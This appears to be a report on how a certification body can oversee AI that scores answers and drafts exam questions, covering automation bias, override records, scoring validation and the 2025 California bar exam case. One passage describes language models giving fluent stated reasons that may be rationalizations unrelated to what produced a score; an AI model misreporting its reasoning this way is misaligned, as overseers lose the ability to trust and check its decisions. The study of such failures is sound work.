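An overseer can pass the test and get worse afterwards, because attention fades when errors are rarer than in the test, where one score in five was wrong. X-ray screeners have the same problem, since hardly any bags contain a weapon. EDPS describes the remedy used there, Threat Image Projection, in which software inserts fictional threats into the images at unpredictable intervals and immediately tells screeners whether they spotted each one. The Council could do the same with answers from dummy candidates, about two in every hundred, as long as they never reach a real candidate's record. The results would be a better guide to an overseer's performance on the job than the qualifying test.

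Examiners may also lose skill when the AI does the scoring and they only approve it. In 2009, ice blocked the speed sensors of Air France Flight 447 and the autopilot disengaged. The pilots failed to recognise a stall, and all 228 people on board died. EDPS attributes the crash partly to the pilots' reliance on automated systems they poorly understood, which left them ill-prepared to fly by hand. One accident with several causes cannot show how quickly skill fades, but examiners may face a similar handover, because they have to mark every answer themselves if the Council switches off a faulty model.

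New examiners are perhaps a greater worry, because they may never acquire the skill. *Large language models in emergency medicine education* warns that trainees who use language models as answer engines may weaken their own diagnostic reasoning, though it bases this partly on viewpoint papers and surveys. New examiners should score a few hundred answers by hand before they see any AI scores.

EDPS recommends periodically testing working operators without the system and rotating them between tasks so that their checks don't become habitual. Each of the Council's examiners could score 30 answers unaided every quarter, which takes three hours. The Council would compare the marks with an agreed key and with the examiner's own earlier results. This would also provide evidence that the Council meets ISO's rule on monitoring examiners. Rotation is harder for a small body, since an examiner who moves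 to reviewing proctoring flags has to qualify for that role too.

### Requalifying after a model change

An overseer qualifies on one version of a system. If the old scoring model marked short answers too low, for example, the Council's examiners would have learned to check those closely. If the new version scored short answers fairly but long, fluent ones too high, the examiners would focus on the wrong answers, and their training might make them worse at catching errors than a newcomer. The EDPS recommends re-evaluating the arrangements for human oversight whenever the system changes, because an update can make earlier training obsolete.

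Fully retesting overseers after every update would be excessive. The Council has to validate the new version before using it, and the results will show whether overseers need retraining. If the new version makes the same kinds of errors about as often as the old one, a short written notice should be enough. If a new kind of error appears, overseers need examples of it and a shorter test, perhaps 40 answers with 10 planted errors, half of them of the new kind. Ten errors are too few to measure anyone's detection rate, but an overseer who misses all five of the new ones should not review the new model's scores yet.

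A certification body that gets no notice of model updates has to test on a schedule. It could have the model score the same set of already marked answers each month, and retest its overseers whenever the scores shift and at least once a year. Until the overseers pass, examiners who have kept in practice can mark the affected answers without the AI.

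## Reading AI outputs and overriding them

Examiners who pass the qualifying test still have to decide whether to trust the AI's score for each answer. To do this, they need to know what the score measures, how certain it is and what evidence it is based on. They also need a set procedure for disagreeing with it, because even experts tend to shift their judgments towards an AI's. Programs can easily count how often examiners disagree with the AI, but this count is very little help in judging whether the examiners are right.

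### What the number means

A score of 13 out of 20 from one model may not mean the same as 13 from another. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), an audit of AI essay scoring, found that two models whose scores correlated equally well with human scores differed by up to 219 points out of 1,000 on the same essays. Correlation shows only that a model ranks essays in much the same order as people. A model that took two marks off every answer to the Council's ten-mark task would correlate perfectly with its examiners and still fail candidates who deserved to pass. An overseer therefore needs to know how harshly the model scores compared with the Council's examiners. In the audit, recalibrating with 30 to 100 essays that people had also scored removed most of the error that recalibration could remove.

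Some systems add a level of certainty to a result, such as "fail, 90 per cent". This should mean that examiners agree with about 90 of every 100 results carrying that label. A model with this property is calibrated, and the Council can check for it. If examiners agree with only 150 of 200 such results, the model is overconfident, and overseers should treat its 90 per cent as 75 per cent.

Language models do not by themselves show how likely a mark is to be correct. Williamson, in *Principles of AI use in marking*, a working paper for the English exams regulator Ofqual, explains that a model's built-in probability concerns which word is likely to come next, not whether the resulting statement is true. Examiners can ask the model how sure it is, but its answer isn't always reliable. *LLM Judges as Raters* found that averaging repeated scores made them more stable but no more accurate, so ten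 scores of 13 may all be one mark too low.

The overseer should also see exactly which text or documents went into the system. Williamson points out that, without further investigation, nobody could tell whether a model had scored only the first half of an answer. Separate marks for each part of an answer help, but less than they seem to, because sub-scores produced in reply to a single request tend to reflect one overall impression. Testing specialists call this a halo. In the audit, requesting each sub-score separately halved the effect.

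### Why a stated reason may not be the real one

A language model can follow its score with a fluent explanation, for instance that Petrie lost a mark on her third answer because she did not name the pump's alarm. The model generates this explanation by predicting likely words, so it may not match what produced the score. Williamson cites a warning from Naismith and colleagues (2023) that GPT-4's stated reasons may be "rationalizations for decisions actually grounded in biasing features". The step-by-step reasoning that some models display has the same weakness. Separate software can estimate how much each word contributed to a score, but it only approximates the scoring model, so its explanations can also mislead.

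An examiner can at least test a stated reason. He adds the name of the alarm to a copy of Petrie's answer and has the model score the copy several times, since its scores may vary. If the score does not rise, the missing name was probably not why she lost the mark, or not the only reason. The test takes a few minutes, so it suits disputed cases but not routine ones.

Some philosophers think that critics hold AI to an unfair standard of transparency. Williamson reports that Zerilli and colleagues (2019) argue that human decisions are hardly more transparent, and few examiners could fully explain why they gave a 3 and not a 4. Maclure (2021) replies that institutions do not depend on one person's account of their own reasoning. Courts have procedures that limit judges' biases, and examination bodies likewise train examiners together and compare their marks. Maclure's argument is more convincing,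 but it also means that an AI score needs procedures of its own.

### Overriding a result, step by step

Suppose an examiner reviews Petrie's four written answers before the Board releases her result. The model has given them 4, 3, 3 and 3, so her total is 83, one mark short.

1. The examiner judges the case. He reads the answers against the scoring guide and enters his own marks, 4, 3, 4 and 3, and the software locks them.
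2. He sees the AI output. The screen now shows the model's mark for each answer, the model's version and the text it received.
3. He compares the two. Only the third answer differs, so he rereads it along with the relevant part of the guide. He should not simply split the difference, because halfway between a right mark and a wrong one is still wrong.
4. He decides. Petrie called the alarm by the name army technicians use, and the guide accepts any recognisable name. He keeps his 4, which brings her total to 84.
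5. He records the reason in a sentence that somebody else could check against her answer. "Disagree with AI" would not do.
6. He escalates the case if it meets criteria set in advance. This override turns a fail into a pass, so a second examiner marks the third answer without seeing either earlier mark. If the two examiners disagree, a senior examiner decides.
7. He feeds the error back. The Board searches the other candidates' answers for the army name, has examiners re-mark those it finds, and reports the fault to the supplier.

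The last step may help more people than the override. The examiner looked at Petrie's answers because she was close to passing, but other candidates who used the same name may have lost a mark without anyone reviewing their answers. Still, the Board should not use overrides to retrain the model until somebody has checked them, since some will be mistakes.

NCCA leaves the contents of the record to each programme. The Board's record might look like this:

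| Field | Entry for Petrie | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Case | Candidate number, third answer | Lets an auditor find the original |
| First judgement and time | 4 marks, 10.42 | Shows whether the examiner later moved towards the AI |
| AI output and version | 3 marks, version 2.1 | Ties the error to one version of the model |
| Final decision and time | 4 marks, 10.47 | Shows what changed and how long it took |
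| Reason and evidence | "Uses army name for the alarm; guide accepts it" | Lets another examiner check the decision |
| Effect | Fail becomes pass | Triggers the second marking |
| People | First and second examiner | Shows who was responsible |
| Follow-up | 31 similar answers re-marked | Shows that the Board looked for the same error elsewhere |

The examiner should also keep a shorter record when he accepts the model's mark, or the Board will never learn how often he was right to accept. He should write the reason in his own words. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a study in which people who wrote with a chatbot's help shifted their own opinions towards those it suggested. A button that drafts the reason for him could perhaps lead an examiner to abandon a correct override.

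### Judging before or after seeing the output

The first step takes the most time. If examiners saw the model's mark at the start and then needed three minutes for each answer instead of six, the Council's 2,664 reviews would take 133 hours instead of 266. But examiners might do very little checking in those three minutes.

Jisc's *The Practicalities of Keeping the Human in the Loop* (2026) reports on a pilot of AI marking in British colleges and universities. AI feedback that looked like a complete evaluation risked steering educators, and their review risked shrinking to a glance before clicking "next". Jisc attributes this not only to laziness but also to the institutions' aim of reducing workload, since an educator who examined everything carefully could reasonably ask what the AI was for. One arrangement that worked was for educators to make notes on the student's work before seeing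 the AI's feedback. These observations come from meetings, forms and interviews, and the pilot did not measure whether the marks improved.

The closest evidence on measurements comes from medicine. Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, asked 28 trained pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images. The experts first worked alone, then repeated the task two weeks later with an AI's estimates. Each time, half the images had a time limit. The AI made the experts more accurate overall. But experts who had been right alone gave a wrong answer after seeing wrong AI advice, at a rate of about 7 per cent. Time pressure made these errors larger but not more frequent. More experienced experts relied less on the AI.

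Estimating a percentage is more like marking than most medical decisions are, because the expert can move part of the way towards the AI. That partial movement is **anchoring**, the pull of a number that a person has already seen. Researchers measure it with the **weight of advice**:

*w* = (*F* − *I*) / (*A* − *I*)

Here *I* is the person's initial judgement, *A* the advice and *F* the final judgement. If a Council examiner first gives an answer 8, sees the AI's 4 and settles on 6, then *w* = (6 − 8)/(4 − 8) = 0.5. A value of 0 means she ignored the advice, and 1 means she adopted it completely. *w* is undefined when her first mark equals the AI's. Rosbach and colleagues cite an average of about 0.3 for advice in general and 0.54 for general practitioners who used AI to assess cancer risk. In their own experiment, which used a related statistical model, the AI's estimate influenced the final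 answer almost as much as the expert's own earlier estimate.

A weight of 0.5 can be reasonable, because the average of two independent estimates of equal quality is usually more accurate than either one alone. It is a problem when the examiner moves as far towards bad advice as towards good, so the Council should calculate the weight separately for answers the model scored correctly and answers it scored wrongly.

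The experiment cannot show that judging first protects anyone, because all the experts did so, and after two weeks they had probably forgotten their first estimates. No published experiment seems to have compared judging before and after seeing the AI's output among examiners marking certification answers. There is still a good reason to judge first near the passing score, because it leaves a record of what the examiner thought before the AI could influence her. Without that record, the Council could not measure anchoring. For a chatbot's replies about fees, checking them afterwards is enough.

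The same caution applies when the second marker is another AI model. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (2026) describes a test in which AI judges scored work from 0 to 5 after receiving a supposed earlier score that was random and always below 4. It concludes that earlier scores compromise the judges' independence. If the Council uses a second model as a check, it should not show that model the first model's score.

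### What makes reviewers miss errors

Some errors are much easier to catch than others. In *Bias in the Loop* (2025), Beck, Eckman and colleagues planted errors in greenhouse gas figures that an AI had supposedly taken from company reports, then had 2,784 online workers check them. Participants caught 82 per cent of the errors that resembled typing mistakes, such as a wrong digit, and about 77 per cent of figures from the wrong year or category, but only 31 per cent of errors that required them to apply one of the task's rules. Examiners may similarly notice a 0 for a full page of writing but overlook a mark that misapplies the scoring guide.

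The effort required to reject an AI figure also affected how often participants did so. Half of them had to enter the correct figure whenever they rejected the AI's, and they rejected fewer than the others. They accepted more wrong figures but also rejected fewer correct ones. Their overall accuracy was 68 per cent, against 66 for the others, but the difference disappeared in a fuller statistical analysis. An override form that takes five minutes, beside an "accept" button that takes a second, could have a similar effect. Asking examiners to enter their own mark in every case makes the effort of accepting and overriding more equal.

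A bonus for the most accurate tenth of participants made no clear difference. People with more negative attitudes to AI were more accurate because they missed fewer errors, although they also rejected more correct figures. Recruiting only sceptics on this evidence would be a mistake, because fewer than half of the participants answered the survey on attitudes and none were checking work in their own profession.

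That last point weakens much of the research on **automation bias**. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counts nine studies that found the bias and four that did not. Five of the nine used online workers with no stake in the task. The evidence was much weaker in studies where experts did work that matched their own jobs, and all four studies that did not find the bias were of this kind. The pathologists and the radiologists in the mammogram experiment show that expertise does not remove the problem, but a certification body should be cautious about applying figures from online workers to its examiners. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that the size of the bias appears to vary with the task, the interface and how accountable people are.

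Studies conflict on whether explanations reduce overreliance on AI. The EDPS describes a 2021 experiment by Jacobs and colleagues in which 220 clinicians chose antidepressants for invented patients. The clinicians chose less accurately when the AI recommended the wrong treatment and gave a limited, easily understood explanation. In 2023, Vasconcelos and colleagues found that explanations could reduce overreliance, particularly when the tasks were hard and the explanations were simple.

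One way to reconcile the two is to ask whether the explanation makes an error quicker to find. If the software highlights the sentence in Petrie's answer that lost a mark, the examiner can check that sentence against the guide. A paragraph on her "limited grasp of alarm functions" gives him nothing specific to check and makes the mark of 3 seem more carefully reasoned than it may be. In either case, he should see the explanation only after entering his own mark.

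### What an override rate can hide

In a hypothetical group of 1,000 Council candidates whose totals are near the passing score, the AI's marks put 50 on the wrong side of it. An examiner reviews all 1,000 results and overrides 40, 20 of them correctly.

| | Overrides | Accepts | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI wrong | 20 | 30 | 50 |
| AI right | 20 | 930 | 950 |
| Total | 40 | 960 | 1,000 |

The 20 correct overrides remove 20 errors, but the 20 wrong ones add 20, because reversing a correct pass-or-fail result makes it wrong. The Council still has 50 errors (50 − 20 + 20) and has paid for 100 hours of an examiner's time.

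Her override rate is 4 per cent, which looks healthy. It is close to the AI's error rate of 5 per cent, and it suggests someone who neither approves everything nor quarrels with everything. But the same rate fits very different reviewers. With *E* errors at the start and *O* overrides, of which *R* are right, the number left is

*E* − *R* + (*O* − *R*) = *E* + *O* − 2*R*

Overriding pass-or-fail results reduces errors only if more than half of the overrides are right, and the override rate does not show whether they are. If an AI made 50 errors and reviewers overrode 40 of its results, the number of errors would fall to 14 if 38 of the overrides were right, but rise to 86 if only two were.

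Overrides can change who is harmed even when the total number of errors stays the same. Suppose the AI's 50 errors were 25 wrongful fails and 25 wrongful passes, and all 40 overrides turned a fail into a pass. The Council would then have 5 wrongful fails and 45 wrongful passes. Complaints would drop, but more incompetent technicians would be repairing hospital equipment.

A very low override rate is no easier to interpret. The EDPS reports an audit of VioGén, a Spanish system that assesses the risk of domestic violence, in which police officers followed its recommendations 95 per cent of the time. The officers might have deferred to the system without thinking, or it might usually have been right. Similarly, if the Council's rate fell from 4 to 1 per cent over a year, the model might have improved or the examiners might have stopped reading.

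To tell these apart, the Council needs four other figures, the first two of which it already knows from the qualifying test:

- The detection rate is 20/50, or 40 per cent.
- The false-override rate is 20/950, or about 2 per cent.
- The share of overrides that were right is 20/40, or 50 per cent.
- The net number of errors removed is 20 − 20 = 0, which the Council should split into wrongful passes and wrongful fails.

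The override log alone cannot provide any of these, because it does not record the correct marks. Other examiners have to re-mark all 40 overridden answers and a random sample of the 960 accepted ones, without seeing the earlier marks. A sample of 300 would contain about nine of the 30 missed errors. Between these checks, planted answers can show whether examiners are still detecting errors. For scores with more than two possible values, the Council should also record how far each final mark is from the correct one, since an examiner may change a 3 to a 5 when the answer deserved a 4.

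### Twelve mistaken assumptions

A certification body that monitors only the override rate could wrongly believe for years that it has its AI under control. *TechDispatch on human oversight of automated decision-making* (European Union, 2025), the EDPS report cited above, lists twelve assumptions that lead organisations to such beliefs and gives a case for each.

| Mistaken assumption | Case |
|---|---|
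| The system will meet only the conditions its designers expected | A Tesla on autopilot failed to detect a white truck against a bright sky |
| It will hand unusual cases to a person | Babylon Health's symptom checker missed signs of heart attacks |
| Automation does not influence human judgement | Radiologists became less accurate when AI suggestions were wrong |
| A decision is not automated if a person supervises it | Police in Durham, England, frequently followed a score for the risk of reoffending |
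| Operators have the authority to decide | An advisory group had no power to alter Ofqual's 2020 grading algorithm |
| People and machines work better together | Boeing 737 MAX pilots struggled to override a system that they had not learned to understand |
| Operators have the means to override | Advisers in Polish job centres had too little time, and some managers forbade overrides |
| Explanations improve oversight | Simple explanations of wrong advice misled clinicians |
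| Oversight makes up for a system's faults | Many doctors lacked the time or knowledge to challenge IBM Watson's cancer treatments |
| Operators know what to do | Basque judges and police often lacked the training to interpret a violence risk score |
| Operators are able to do it | The safety driver of an Uber test car was watching television when it killed a pedestrian |
| Operators have fitting intentions | Robodebt staff worked to targets for the volume of debt notices |

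Twelve failures cannot show how often oversight fails, and several also had other causes. The Ofqual case is the most similar to certification. The algorithm adjusted grades using each school's past results, and about 40 per cent of students received lower grades than their teachers had predicted. The people advising on it could object but had no power to change anything.

The fourth assumption has the widest consequences. The EDPS advises organisations to treat a system as if it were autonomous when operators rely heavily on its recommendations. The Council would then assume that its AI decided all 1,000 results until it had evidence that the examiner's review made a difference.

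### Does oversight excuse bad systems?

The EDPS warns that reliance on human operators can legitimise defective systems, citing Ben Green's 2022 critique of policies that require human oversight of government algorithms. The argument is that an organisation which expects people to catch errors has less reason to test the system properly, and that the presence of a reviewer reassures the public whether or not the reviewer catches anything. The reviewer is also the easiest person to blame when something goes wrong. Madeleine Elish calls such a person a "moral crumple zone", because they protect the system by absorbing the blame, as the crumple zone of a car absorbs the force of a crash.

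In the Council's example, this could happen without any dishonesty. The Council could truthfully tell all 1,000 candidates that a qualified examiner had reviewed their results, even though the review had not reduced the total number of errors.

One reply is that oversight often fails because organisations neglect what it needs. The EDPS, drawing on Sterz and colleagues (2024), says overseers need a means of intervening, relevant information, freedom to use their judgement, and intentions that fit the role. The Polish advisers plainly lacked some of these. But this reply does not answer the whole critique, since the radiologists in the mammogram experiment were free to reject the suggestions and still followed many wrong ones.

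Johann Laux (2023) goes further by proposing to build distrust into oversight. Organisations would have to justify using a system at all, rotate its overseers, involve several people in decisions and limit each overseeing body's powers. They would also have to test the oversight itself and publish the results, and people could challenge decisions in court. A small certification body could adopt much of this, for instance by rotating its second examiners and publishing detection rates. Laux accepts that these measures would not guarantee safe AI, and the EDPS adds that they may not work where an organisation's own norms are biased.

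The critique shows that certification bodies should not count on the reviewer when deciding whether a system is good enough to use, but it does not show that they should remove the reviewer, which would leave a faulty system just as faulty. The Council should first require the model to score validation answers accurately with nobody correcting it. It should then compare results on the same answers from the model alone, from examiners alone and from the two together. If the model makes 50 errors alone and 50 with an examiner, the Council has to improve the review or stop claiming it as a safeguard.

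For some tasks even this comparison is impossible, because good examiners do not agree on the right mark. *LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats* (2026) recommends treating AI outputs for such tasks as descriptive aids rather than authoritative judgements. An override can only correct a score if there is a better one, so in these cases a certification body should fix the question or the scoring guide before addressing the AI.

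## Overseeing AI that writes and scores examinations

A faulty question is easiest to fix before any candidate sees it. When a language model drafts the questions, the experts who review them must find and fix these faults first. Experts catch many factual errors, but they often approve questions that turn out to be too easy, and some that strong candidates get wrong more often than weak ones. Scoring is easier to check, because an examiner can mark answers the AI has scored and compare the results.

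### What NCCA leaves to people

NCCA lets AI help at every stage of making and scoring an examination, but reserves the decisions for people.

| Stage | What AI may do | What people must do |
|---|---|---|
| Job analysis (Standard 14) | Analyse data about the job | Ask certified people or intended candidates directly, and validate the AI's findings |
| Exam content (15) | Summarise the job analysis | Decide how much weight each topic gets |
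| Question writing (16) | Draft and organise questions | Review everything the AI generates |
| Translation (16) | Translate questions | Approve the translation before use |
| Passing standard (17) | Suggest a change | Set the standard |
| Scoring (19) | Produce preliminary scores | Audit and validate pass-or-fail decisions |
| Evaluating questions (20) | Recommend keeping, revising or dropping a question | Make that decision |

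Standard 13 adds that panels of subject-matter experts must do the critical work, and that people must choose the panels. The rule on weights would matter if, for example, an AI summary of the Board's job analysis recommended 30 questions on batteries because technicians mention them so often. The experts might settle on 15, since a flat battery sets off an alarm while a calibration error can harm a patient unnoticed.

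NCCA requires experts to review all AI-generated content, including questions, but not every score. This makes sense for the Board, which might need 150 new questions a year but has 16,000 case answers to score.

A certification body with thousands of AI-drafted questions may want software to shorten the list before experts review it. *What Reaches Expert Review?* (2026) describes software that compares drafts, identifies likely duplicates and assembles a set for experts. The experts should also review a sample of the rejects because, although a discarded draft can't harm a candidate, the software might discard nearly every draft on a rare topic.

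Software that looks for flaws in exam questions needs more caution. In *AI-Enabled Quality Assurance for Multiple-Choice Assessment Items*, Moore and Diana (2026) reviewed fourteen research reports and found that programs with high overall accuracy are often poor at detecting actual flaws. If 10 of 200 questions have two correct answers, a program that never reports this flaw still classifies 95 per cent of the questions correctly.

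### One question from draft to examination

Suppose a language model writes this question for the Board:

A nurse reckons a pump is "on a go-slow". It is set to deliver 100 ml an hour but delivers 92 ml in a one-hour bench test. What should the technician do first?

- (a) Recalibrate the pump
- (b) Check that the tubing is the type the manufacturer specifies
- (c) Replace the motor
- (d) Return the pump to the ward

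The model gives (a) as the correct answer. The reviewers answer the question before they see the model's answer, so that it does not influence them, and most choose (b). The pump squeezes fluid through the tubing, so the wrong tubing changes how much it delivers. If a technician recalibrated the pump with the wrong tubing, it would become inaccurate as soon as a nurse fitted the correct tubing. The reviewers change the answer key to (b).

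The reviewers then check that (b) is the only defensible answer. One technician argues for (a), because her hospital recalibrates any pump that is more than 5 per cent out. The reviewers add to the question that the pump passed calibration the day before with the correct tubing, which makes (a) hard to defend. For fairness, they also delete the nurse's remark, because a candidate who learned English as an adult may not know what a "go-slow" is, and repairing a pump doesn't require knowing the phrase.

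Copied content is harder to spot, because a language model can reproduce text that its developer used in training. The reviewers compare the question with the Board's own question bank, published practice tests and manufacturers' manuals. They should not paste the question into a public chatbot to check for copying, because NCCA requires precautions against accidentally making content public. The same risk arises when staff give a model old examination questions as examples. For this reason, Anschuetz, Stricker and colleagues withheld the detailed plan of a Swiss medical examination from ChatGPT, which then had trouble covering some topics (*AI-augmented versus expert-authored multiple-choice questions*, 2026).

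Finally, the Board includes the question in an examination without counting it towards anyone's score, and 400 candidates answer it. A psychometrician ranks them by total score and compares the top and bottom 27 per cent, which is 108 people in each group.

| Answer | All 400 | Top 108 | Bottom 108 |
|---|---|---|---|
| (a) Recalibrate | 100 | 16 | 38 |
| (b) Check the tubing | 240 | 81 | 43 |
| (c) Replace the motor | 52 | 10 | 22 |
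| (d) Return to the ward | 8 | 1 | 5 |

The **difficulty** is the share of candidates who answer correctly, here 240/400 or 0.60. A higher value means an easier question. The **discrimination** is the share of the top group who answer correctly minus the share of the bottom group who do, here 81/108 − 43/108 = 0.35. *AI versus human-generated multiple-choice questions for medical education* (Law, So and colleagues, 2025) treats 0.30 or more as good for a high-stakes medical examination. Only 2 per cent of candidates chose (d), so the experts might replace it with a more tempting wrong answer and try the question again.

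If the reviewers had kept the model's key, the discrimination would have been 16/108 − 38/108 = −0.20. A negative value means weak candidates earn the mark more often than strong ones, often because the key is wrong or the wording is ambiguous. But good statistics do not prove that a question is correct. If most technicians had learned the same outdated procedure, the best candidates would choose it too.

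### How well experts catch flaws

Law and colleagues had six specialists review 100 questions written by ChatGPT-4o and 100 written by 26 experts. The questions were for the examination that doctors take to enter emergency medicine training in Hong Kong.

| Problem that reviewers found | AI questions | Expert questions |
|---|---|---|
| Factual error | 6 | 4 |
| Irrelevant to emergency medicine | 6 | 0 |
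| Unsuitable difficulty | 14 | 1 |
| Duplicate or similar question | 14 | 7 |
| Flaw in construction | 37 | 35 |
| Grammar or spelling error | 0 | 24 |

The reviewers knew which questions came from AI and may have examined those more closely. AI reduced the total work from 96 hours to 24.5, almost entirely by saving drafting time. Review took 15 hours for the AI set and 17 for the other set, so a certification body that wants to save more time will be tempted to cut the review.

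The reviewers approved both sets of questions after revisions, but the 24 doctors who took both answered 78 per cent of the AI questions correctly and 69 per cent of the experts' questions. They took the AI set as a mock examination three weeks before the real one, when they had presumably studied less, so the difference in difficulty could be larger than the difference in scores.

The Swiss study found a similar difference in a real gynaecology and obstetrics examination. Anschuetz and colleagues discarded half of ChatGPT's 90 drafts at the first screening, most often because the questions were too simple or had structural flaws such as implausible wrong answers. A board of about 15 specialists, without knowing who had written each question, then approved 23 of the remaining 45 AI questions and 15 of 23 expert questions. The examination included 12 of the AI questions, which the 304 candidates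 answered correctly 84.7 per cent of the time, against 73.5 per cent for new expert questions and 69.4 per cent for reused ones. The AI questions separated strong candidates from weak ones about as well as the others did, but they were more likely to have every wrong answer chosen by fewer than 5 per cent of candidates.

Experts also miss flaws in questions that people write. The Swiss examination reused 94 questions that experts had approved and psychometricians had analysed after earlier sittings, and the examiners still had to drop five for factual or formal reasons.

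Smaller studies give a more favourable picture of AI. *Psychometric properties and detectability of GPT-4o–generated multiple-choice questions compared with human-authored items* found no significant difference in difficulty or discrimination between AI-generated and human-written questions among 48 in a mock examination on medical imaging. In *Fine-Tuned Large Language Models for Generating Multiple-Choice Questions in Anesthesiology*, 15 AI questions and 14 by teaching staff had similar statistics, and the one question the researchers dropped for negative discrimination was written by a member of staff. With so few questions, these studies could easily have missed a moderate difference.

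Much of the other research relies on expert opinion alone, and *Assessing the Quality of AI-Generated Exams* (2025) criticises most earlier work for not using candidates' answers as well. *Evaluating artificial intelligence-generated multiple-choice questions in clinical pathology*, for example, reports that experts discarded 25 per cent of 260 AI questions, edited 33 per cent and kept 42 per cent unchanged. These figures show how much work reviewers do but not what they overlook. To measure how often its reviewers catch flaws, a certification body would have to plant questions with known flaws among the drafts, as it can plant known errors among the scores.

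### The California bar examination of February 2025

About 4,200 people took a new version of California's licensing examination for lawyers in February 2025. The State Bar of California, which runs it, wanted to offer a remote option, but its usual supplier, the National Conference of Bar Examiners (NCBE), does not allow remote use of its questions. The California State Auditor (2026) reports in *The February 2025 Bar Exam* that the State Bar hired the test preparation company Kaplan in August 2024. That left six months to write and check the questions, a process that can take NCBE up to three years.

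In October, staff realised they lacked questions on some topics and asked ACS Ventures, the State Bar's psychometric consultants, to write more. ACS used ChatGPT to do so. It had already used ChatGPT to write 14 questions for a trial in November, 11 of which went into the examination. In its April 2025 petition, *Request That the Supreme Court Approve Proposed Raw Passing Score*, the State Bar said that ACS had edited the drafts to give them a standard structure. ACS had not checked them for accuracy, bias or suitability for new lawyers. Kaplan's contract allowed AI only to improve work that people had created and required Kaplan to disclose any use of it, but the contract with ACS had no such terms.

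Panels made up mainly of law teachers and recently licensed lawyers reviewed every question without knowing its source. One lawyer then checked the questions for legal accuracy across all seven subjects, a job the National Conference of Bar Examiners gives to 14 specialists. He did not see 23 of the questions at this stage, partly because time was short and partly because the State Bar of California wanted to preserve their statistics from the November trial. Twelve days before the examination, the State Bar asked him to look at all 200. He found minor errors in 60 and possible legal inaccuracies in six, but it was too late to correct them because the State Bar had already printed the papers and uploaded the questions. The State Bar later told the court that an expert had reviewed every question before the examination, which was true only because of this final check.

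The California State Auditor compared the questions' performance by source:

| | ACS, using ChatGPT | Kaplan | First-year law students' exam |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions used | 29 | 117 | 54 |
| Questions with statistical problems | 13 (45%) | 19 (16%) | 8 (15%) |
| Questions removed from scoring | 6 (21%) | 17 (15%) | 6 (11%) |

The AI questions clearly did worse. In the petition, the State Bar of California reported an average discrimination (the correlation between each question and the total score) of 0.18 for the AI questions it scored, close to Kaplan's 0.21. But it had already removed the worst AI questions, and its own figures for all 29 average about 0.13. The sample is small, 21 of the 29 questions covered only two subjects, and ACS wrote them in a hurry, so the case cannot show how ChatGPT would do in a careful process.

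All six AI questions the State Bar removed had negative discrimination. On one criminal law question, only 34 per cent of candidates chose the keyed answer, while half chose a single other option. In his final check, the expert did not class any of these six as legally doubtful. The six questions he did doubt came from Kaplan and the first-year examination, and all of them had positive discrimination. Two had been among the best performers in the November trial. As *Automated item evaluation* (2026) also notes, reviewers and statistics can each miss problems that the other reveals, so a certification body needs both.

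The panels had raised issues with 17 (59 per cent) of the 29 questions that the State Bar eventually removed. The expert saw 25 of the 29 in his first review and approved them all after making his own edits. The California State Auditor considers this a poor result, and it probably is. However, the audit does not report what share of the sound questions the panels also criticised. If they criticised 59 per cent of those too, their reviews were no better than chance at predicting which questions would be removed.

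Staff did not tell the State Bar's executive director or governing bodies about the use of AI. Nobody now at the State Bar can identify who decided to ask ACS for questions. The California Supreme Court, which has the final say on admitting lawyers, learned of the AI use in April 2025. According to At the Lectern's *AI, the bar exam, and the Supreme Court* (2025), the State Bar had disclosed it towards the end of a press release. On 2 May the court accepted the proposed scoring but ordered a return to NCBE's questions for July. Bloomberg Tax's *California Justices Accept Bar Exam Scoring Despite AI News* (2025) quotes the court's continuing concern about the "previously undisclosed use of artificial intelligence". The scoring adjustments, which made up for crashes and other technical failures rather than for the AI questions, raised the pass rate from about 36 to 65 per cent.

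The State Bar of California now requires its board's approval before anyone uses AI to draft questions, and plans to recruit three experts for each subject. The California State Auditor recommends the same review process for all questions, whatever their source, with enough time to make corrections. It also recommends that the State Bar separate its contractors' roles, because one contractor, ACS, had written questions, run the review panels and analysed the results. The State Bar agreed with all the recommendations.

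NCCA's rule that experts must review all AI-generated content would not have prevented these problems, since the panels did review all of it. The State Bar lacked trial data for 165 of the 200 questions and time to act on the reviews. A certification body in the same position should postpone the new questions or leave them unscored.

### Validating a scoring model

To validate a scoring model, a certification body has examiners mark a sample of answers without seeing the AI's marks, then compares the two sets of marks. Ideally, two examiners mark each answer independently, because their agreement with each other shows how much agreement it is reasonable to expect from the AI.

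Suppose the Board does this for 500 candidates, with each candidate's case answers marked out of a total of 20. The AI's total matches the examiners' for 200 candidates and differs by one mark for another 200, by two for 80 and by three for 20. **Exact agreement** is therefore 40 per cent. This measure is easy to understand, but it counts a one-mark error the same as a ten-mark error.

**Quadratic weighted kappa** corrects for chance agreement, as Cohen's kappa does, but penalises large differences more heavily than small ones. One way to write it is

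κ = 1 − *D* / *R*

Here *D* is the average squared difference between the AI's and the examiners' marks, and *R* is what that average would be if each AI mark were paired with a random candidate's examiner mark. For the Board,

*D* = (200 × 1² + 80 × 2² + 20 × 3²) / 500 = 1.4

*R* equals the variance of the AI's marks, plus the variance of the examiners' marks, plus the square of the difference between their averages. If both sets of marks average 13 with a standard deviation of 3, *R* = 9 + 9 + 0 = 18, so κ = 1 − 1.4/18 ≈ 0.92.

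If another model gives every candidate exactly one mark too few, *D* is 1 and *R* is 9 + 9 + 1 = 19, so κ is about 0.95. This second model has the higher kappa even though it never gives the right mark, and it would fail every candidate who deserves exactly 84, including Petrie. The Board should therefore also report the average difference between the AI's and the examiners' marks, which would reveal the problem.

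Kappa also depends on how much candidates' marks vary. If the first model made the same errors in a group whose marks had a standard deviation of 1.5, *R* would be 4.5 and kappa would fall to 0.69. A supplier's kappa from a very mixed group of students may therefore be higher than any the Board could achieve with trained technicians as candidates.

The Board should calculate the average difference between the AI's marks and the examiners' marks separately for each group of candidates. Suppose 25 of the 500 wrote in a second language, and the AI gave them an average of one mark less than the examiners did, with no average difference for the other 475. The overall difference would be only 0.05 of a mark, too small to notice. With 25 people, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the group's average difference would be about half a mark either way, so the Board could detect a gap of one mark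 but might miss a smaller one. Adding another 75 such candidates to the sample would halve the interval.

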